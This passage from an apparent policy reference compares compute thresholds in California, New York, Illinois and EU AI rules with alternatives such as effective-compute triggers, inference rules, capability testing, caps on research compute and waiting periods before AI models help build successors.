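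The California Legislature wrote that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to frontier models, but only the legislature can change them.

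New York's first report with recommended changes is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. By then, Illinois will have had its threshold for two and a half years. Over that time, methods improving 3x a year would cut the compute an ability needs about 15-fold, and methods improving 16x a year would cut it about 1,000-fold.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold, but Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Ansari also reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. That would match the American laws and remove duties from many models that are now ordinary. It would also exempt any new model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the best open-weight models may well be in that range.

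A rising threshold and a falling one are both defensible because they serve different purposes. A rising threshold suits a law meant to provide early information about new abilities, which the largest developers usually reach first, but it doesn't address the later point when many people can train a model with the same ability. A falling threshold would address that, but each cut would bring in more developers who are harder to find and less able to pay for compliance.

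### Why lawmakers still use compute

Regulators can use training compute to act before a model exists, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Benchmark scores, loss and token prices are only available later. California, for example, treats a company as a frontier developer once it has begun a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

Compute is also easier to count than most things about a model. A company can estimate it by multiplying its chips' speed, utilisation and running time. Two careful estimates may differ by a factor of two or three, which Heim and Koessler consider tolerable when the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. Their view is reasonable for models well above or below a threshold, but a difference that size leaves room for argument about models close to one, such as GPT-4.5.

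High compute thresholds also exempt most developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that cutting-edge training costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised chips, so a high threshold spares academics and small companies. The article adds that large training runs sometimes produce abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of. GPT-3's early versions could barely do arithmetic, but their scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities can appear in the same way, regulators have reason to examine every very large run closely, whatever the previous model could do.

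Few people in this debate think compute measures danger directly. Heim and Koessler want thresholds used as a first filter to pick out models for notification, testing and risk assessment. They think test results, not the FLOP count, should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They would accept precautions based on compute alone if a company could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

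Bommasani and colleagues reach much the same conclusion with more reservations. They advise against using training compute alone because efficient methods quickly make a threshold out of date, different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and training compute doesn't measure how many people use a model. They add that developers are shifting compute from training to use, and that distillation and synthetic data make compute harder to count. They recommend that lawmakers who do use compute treat it as an easy way to screen developers, and keep the power to change both the measure and the threshold.

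The state laws broadly follow this advice. They require reports and risk assessments for models above the compute threshold but don't ban them. Their weakness is that they have no equivalent of the EU's power to include a dangerous model that took less compute.

### The case against compute

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on an essay by the company's head of research, Sara Hooker, doubts that compute is even a good filter. It argues that compute is only weakly linked to capability, and capability to risk. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can make a model more capable without more compute, and a model's risk also depends on its training data, safety work and uses. As evidence, the paper lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B outscoring Falcon 180B.

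These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. They compare parameter counts, which can differ from training compute because a small model can train on far more text. The winning models were also newer and used better methods, so a fixed threshold does go out of date. But the examples don't show that more compute stops helping a developer who uses the best current methods, and the earlier comparisons within model families suggest it helps a lot. Cohere, which sells AI models, also has a commercial interest in lighter rules.

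Its point about risk is better supported. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview would probably have had almost the same compute count, although the later one was much better at hacking.

Cohere objected in 2024 that regulators would miss present harms because probably no existing model met the thresholds. That was doubtful for the EU threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, released two months earlier, was trained with 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It was probably true for the 10^26 threshold, which Grok 4 has since passed.

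### Loopholes and honest counting

A legal compute threshold also gives developers a reason to stay under it. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos have warned that four techniques could serve as legal loopholes: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model runs (inference). The state laws reduce the first problem by counting fine-tuning compute, but they don't address the use of more inference. MIRI estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute can get the same result with about 25 times as much inference, at least up to a point. A developer could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the state threshold, and have customers pay for the extra inference.

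Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer that trains with less compute will usually get a weaker and therefore less risky model. This is true when methods stay the same. They treat efficiency gains as gradual progress rather than evasion, but a company that switches to a more efficient method because of the law is both making progress and evading the threshold.

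Regulators also rely on developers to count compute honestly. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical check on the reported figures. Checks are possible in principle, since cloud companies already record chips and hours for billing, and software can identify AI training from patterns of power and network use with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to hide it. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads a run across several providers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied.

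The large American developers have little reason to lie now, because their revenue is far above the legal cutoff and their big training runs are hard to hide. False reporting would matter more if crossing the threshold brought heavier burdens than paperwork, audits and fines of up to $3 million.

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, analyses an international agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold and require states to move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. The threshold would have to keep falling as methods improved. A late update could let someone build a model the agreement exists to prevent, whereas a late update to a reporting rule loses some information.

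Each cut to the threshold would bring smaller clusters under the agreement, and inspectors would have to find them. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so once anyone has built it, governments would have to watch far more hardware. If progress continued long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough for training too, and compute limits would stop working. Barnett concludes that a ban lasting more than a few months would probably also need restrictions on research into better algorithms. These restrictions would be much harder to verify than the number of chips, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves.

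## Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and legislators may take years to change it. Some proposed alternatives still count training compute but let the threshold change. The rest count something else, test models directly, or limit how fast a company can build its next model.

### Lowering the line on a schedule

A law could state in advance how fast its threshold falls:

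> Threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ (assumed yearly gain in efficiency)^t

Barnett's proposed international agreement would need a falling limit of this kind. The formula depends entirely on algorithmic efficiency, the least certain of the four cost measures. If a law assumes efficiency improves 3x a year but the compute followers need actually falls 16x a year, the lower end of MIRI's range, then after two years the threshold has dropped from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the original ability would then take only 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 28 times less than the threshold. If the law assumes 16x and the true rate is 3x, the threshold ends up 28 times too low and covers models that cost under $1 million to train.

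A regulator could measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, instead of assuming a rate, by finding each year the smallest training run that matches a fixed reference model on private questions. A threshold based on this measurement would always lag slightly, and companies that prefer a high threshold would have a reason not to disclose their most efficient runs.

### Setting the line relative to the largest models

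A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. According to Parekh, the legislation Amodei now proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A simple relative threshold would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Grok 4 is the largest known run, so the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year, it would pass 6 × 10^27 FLOP in three years.

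A threshold set relative to the largest training run depends on training compute, which is determined by spending and FLOP per dollar, and it needs no estimate of algorithmic efficiency. It keeps the number of regulated companies small. But the largest run may be secret, so a regulator would need confidential reports from every leading developer. One company's much larger run could also immediately exempt its rivals from regulation, even though their models had not become any safer.

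A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run's compute is nearly useless for tracking the spread of an ability. The threshold rises 5x a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls at least 3x, so the ratio between them grows at least 15x a year. At 15x, an ability that first appeared in the largest model would drop below a one-tenth threshold in about ten months. If catch-up progress cut the compute needed by 16x a year, it would take about six months.

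### Multiples of effective compute

Three companies once wrote triggers of this kind into their safety policies. Each measured the increase in effective compute since its last tested model, so that better methods counted as well as more chips. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework used 2x, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework used 6x. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests after every three months of fine-tuning.

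How often such a trigger fires depends on how fast effective compute grows. The table uses the illustrative 15x a year from the start of this reference and 52x a year, which assumes methods improve 10x a year, as Ho guesses, instead of 3x.

| Trigger | Time between tests at 15x a year | At 52x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6x (Google DeepMind) | 8 months | 5 months |

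Claude Mythos Preview would have set off the trigger. If it took about five times as much compute as its predecessor, as Todd inferred from its price, it would have passed the 4x mark even without better methods.

The post-training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 used far too few FLOP to reach any of the three triggers, but it might pass all of them if measured by its effect on performance. A company has to choose how to convert performance gains into FLOP, and outsiders can't check that choice. A limit on pretraining loss needs no conversion but doesn't cover post-training.

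All three companies have since dropped their fixed multiples. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and the company now publishes regular risk reports and bases its thresholds on what models can do. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, both of which the company had updated since its previous report. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to capability levels.

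### Total research spending

A law could cover companies instead of models, with a trigger based on a company's annual spending on AI research. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies may improve their best models without releasing them, which Ord (2025) gives as a reason to take the idea seriously in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

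Ord writes that this could happen if a company gives a model much more computation per answer, trains a new model to produce equally good answers without the extra computation, and then repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and within 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord had not seen a laboratory make the method work for language models, and he thought it might stall. If it did work, the EU's threshold would count the computation, but the developer's duties would begin only when the model reached the EU market. A rule based on research spending would apply to the company throughout development.

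Suppose a rule applied to companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on research compute. OpenAI spent five times that in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai have reported spending less than a quarter of it. The rule would cover the companies most likely to reach a new ability first, and it would include the compute used for experiments and abandoned runs, which a FLOP count leaves out. But it would miss Z.ai, whose open-weight model GLM-5.3 is skilled at hacking.

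The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues in its comments on the draft California report that the special challenges of these models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, who vary considerably. That counts against relying on company size alone. Spending is still a sensible way to choose which companies must disclose their records, because a company knows its research budget before it starts training. Lawmakers would also have to say how to count chips that a company owns, rents or uses through a partner.

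### Counting inference compute

Ord's main concern is that extra computation at the time of use, called inference, can replace training. He cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. MIRI's ratio is similar, with about 16,000 times more inference making up for a thousandfold cut in training compute. Companies also keep finding ways to raise the point at which extra inference stops helping.

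Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above perhaps 10^24 FLOP if they have been trained to make good use of long reasoning. The lower threshold would probably cover DeepSeek-R1, since pretraining its base model, V3, took roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation. But most serious developers now train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would in practice become the main one, at a training cost of only about $2 million. Ord also warns that adding a second threshold would blur a clear boundary.

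A limit on the inference used for a single task would be even harder to set. If a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 processes 50 million tokens, the budget AISI allowed for a long hacking attempt, it performs about 4 × 10^18 operations. One H100 could do this in about four hours, and it is less than a ten-millionth of the states' training threshold. Millions of harmless users run jobs of that size, so regulators couldn't identify an attacker by counting operations.

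Regulators could instead place duties on the companies that run models for others. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of doing this into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For example, cloud providers could check who their customers are and keep records, or a provider could prove which model it is running. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 rely on technology already in commercial use. His ratings look reasonably stable, though the check on them was small. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

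The technology works much less well against someone determined to evade it. None of the 20 checks is adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards built into it. Ansari's ratings also assume that a major commercial provider runs the model. The attackers that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 used open models or illegal resellers, the two routes these checks cover worst.

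Ansari says the existing compute thresholds do not account for inference, and would keep them only as a first screen. Ord notes a partial exception in the EU, where the code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk.

Inference rules depend on price per token and cost per task, and are most relevant to when many people can afford an ability. High inference costs slow that spread. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. Ord points out that this offers little protection against someone who needs only a few answers, such as help with a weapon. For hacking, the price of a single attack is already a small obstacle.

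### Capability tests after a compute filter

Testing models directly for dangerous capabilities avoids the need for any of the four cost measures. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a filter to decide which models to test. Ord notes that the EU could do without the filter because the AI Office already has the power to designate models based on their capabilities alone.

Support for compulsory tests has grown in 2026. In June, Amodei called for tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. According to Parekh, government agencies or licensed testers would run the tests, and the government could block internal training runs as well as releases.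 Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train.

A capability-based system needs testers, methods and clear definitions, most of which don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework covers how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to measure capabilities or who would assess them.

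Even a well-staffed test can be hard, as a dispute at Anthropic shows. One threshold in the company's policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company told investors the next day that the threshold had been met. The two statements are compatible, since the second concerned the company's expected progress rather than one model. But METR's range for the speed-up was so wide that no tester could say with confidence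 whether the pace had doubled.

Tests also come late and can miss abilities when token budgets are small, so Ord wants testers to assume large token budgets. A compute filter as high as the one in the state laws would keep models like GLM-5.3 from being tested. A regulator could drop the filter for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them, but once a model has been released, its developer can't withdraw it.

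### Capping the share of compute used for research

The options so far determine which models or companies a rule covers. Two recent proposals instead target the pace of development, so they apply whether or not a particular model is dangerous.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a plan from the AI Futures Project. Companies would publish how they divide their computation, an outside auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. An example on the project's website shows the change:

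| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would log the user, chip type and hours of every job on its chips. It would convert the hours to a common unit, such as the output of an H100, and classify each job. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category so that readers can judge the classification. Companies could begin by publishing the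 reports under SB 53 and later include them in financial statements, where false figures carry serious liability.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute 4.4-fold, and if total compute at OpenAI and Anthropic keeps growing 4.5x to 6x a year, that growth would make up the cut in 10 to 12 months. A cap on a share therefore cuts research compute once but doesn't slow its later growth. Larsen and Dean say a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

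The cap depends on total compute, and therefore on spending and FLOP per dollar. It also slows algorithmic progress if new methods need large experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. If AI researchers can find better methods with little compute, the cap will slow that progress less.

The other weakness is cheating. Dean and Larsen think companies could evade the basic version, for instance by running experiments on someone else's chips or labelling capabilities research as something else. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 15%, the cap, could be using 21%, which is 40% over it.

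An earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), tried to avoid arguments over labels. It suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work whose code and outputs they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check only that the safety work was public, and a company would be unlikely to publish its most valuable discoveries. The government would track capabilities with a score such as the ECI and adjust the shares.

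Parekh reports that in September Amodei suggested both a limit on research compute and a block on models that become more capable without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers the block to the limit because it rewards companies for making models safer, not merely for slowing down. That is a fair point, but the block brings back the difficulty of measuring capabilities.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

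Amodei's other pacing proposal would limit how soon a company can use a new model to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November he proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors.

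Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the proposed 60-to-90-day restriction as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research into making future models more capable, though safety and security teams can still use it. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to competitive pressure and investors.

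A waiting period before a company may use a new model for research needs no FLOP count, price or efficiency estimate. Its effect depends on how much better the new model is than the one the company may still use. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest model's horizon would be about 9% longer than the usable model's with a 14-day wait, and about 1.5 times as long with a 60-day wait. With the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, it would be almost six times as long. Time horizons actually rise in jumps as new models arrive, so these figures are averages at best.

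*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because research continues on the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The results depend on the forecasting model, but the reasoning is sound whenever releases are close together. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude were needed and all work stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days.

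Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement, and a pause in AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has planned a bill that would go further than a waiting period by banning self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and adding criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

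A company could weaken a waiting period by calling a model a minor update, by continuing to train it so that the period never starts, or by describing capabilities research as safety work. Outsiders would need to see which models the company's researchers use. Dean and Larsen suggest that the researchers' compute logs could show this, and Amodei relies on embedded evaluators, outside staff with roughly the access of an employee. Both pacing proposals also leave followers free to catch up, although Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer new methods to steal.

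### Matching each option to a purpose

| Option | Cost measure it depends on | Purpose it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line lowered on a schedule | Algorithmic efficiency | Tracking spread | A wrong rate puts the line far too high or too low |
| Line relative to the largest models | Spending and FLOP per dollar | Catching the first model | Copies of an ability drop out within a year |
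| Multiple of effective compute | Training compute and algorithmic efficiency | Catching the first model, inside a company | No agreed way to count post-training |
| Total research spending | Training cost, including experiments | Catching the first model, even if unreleased | Misses cheap followers |
| Rules on inference | Price per token and cost per task | Slowing spread through commercial providers | Misses open-weight models that people run themselves |
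| Capability tests after a compute filter | None for the tests, training compute for the filter | Confirming the first model | Comes late, and the filter misses small models |
| Capability tests on every leading open-weight model | None | Tracking spread | The developer can't withdraw the model |
| Cap on the share of compute for research | Spending and FLOP per dollar | Delaying the first model | A single step down that growth soon makes up |
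| Waiting period before AI improves AI | None | Delaying the first model | Research continues on the previous model |
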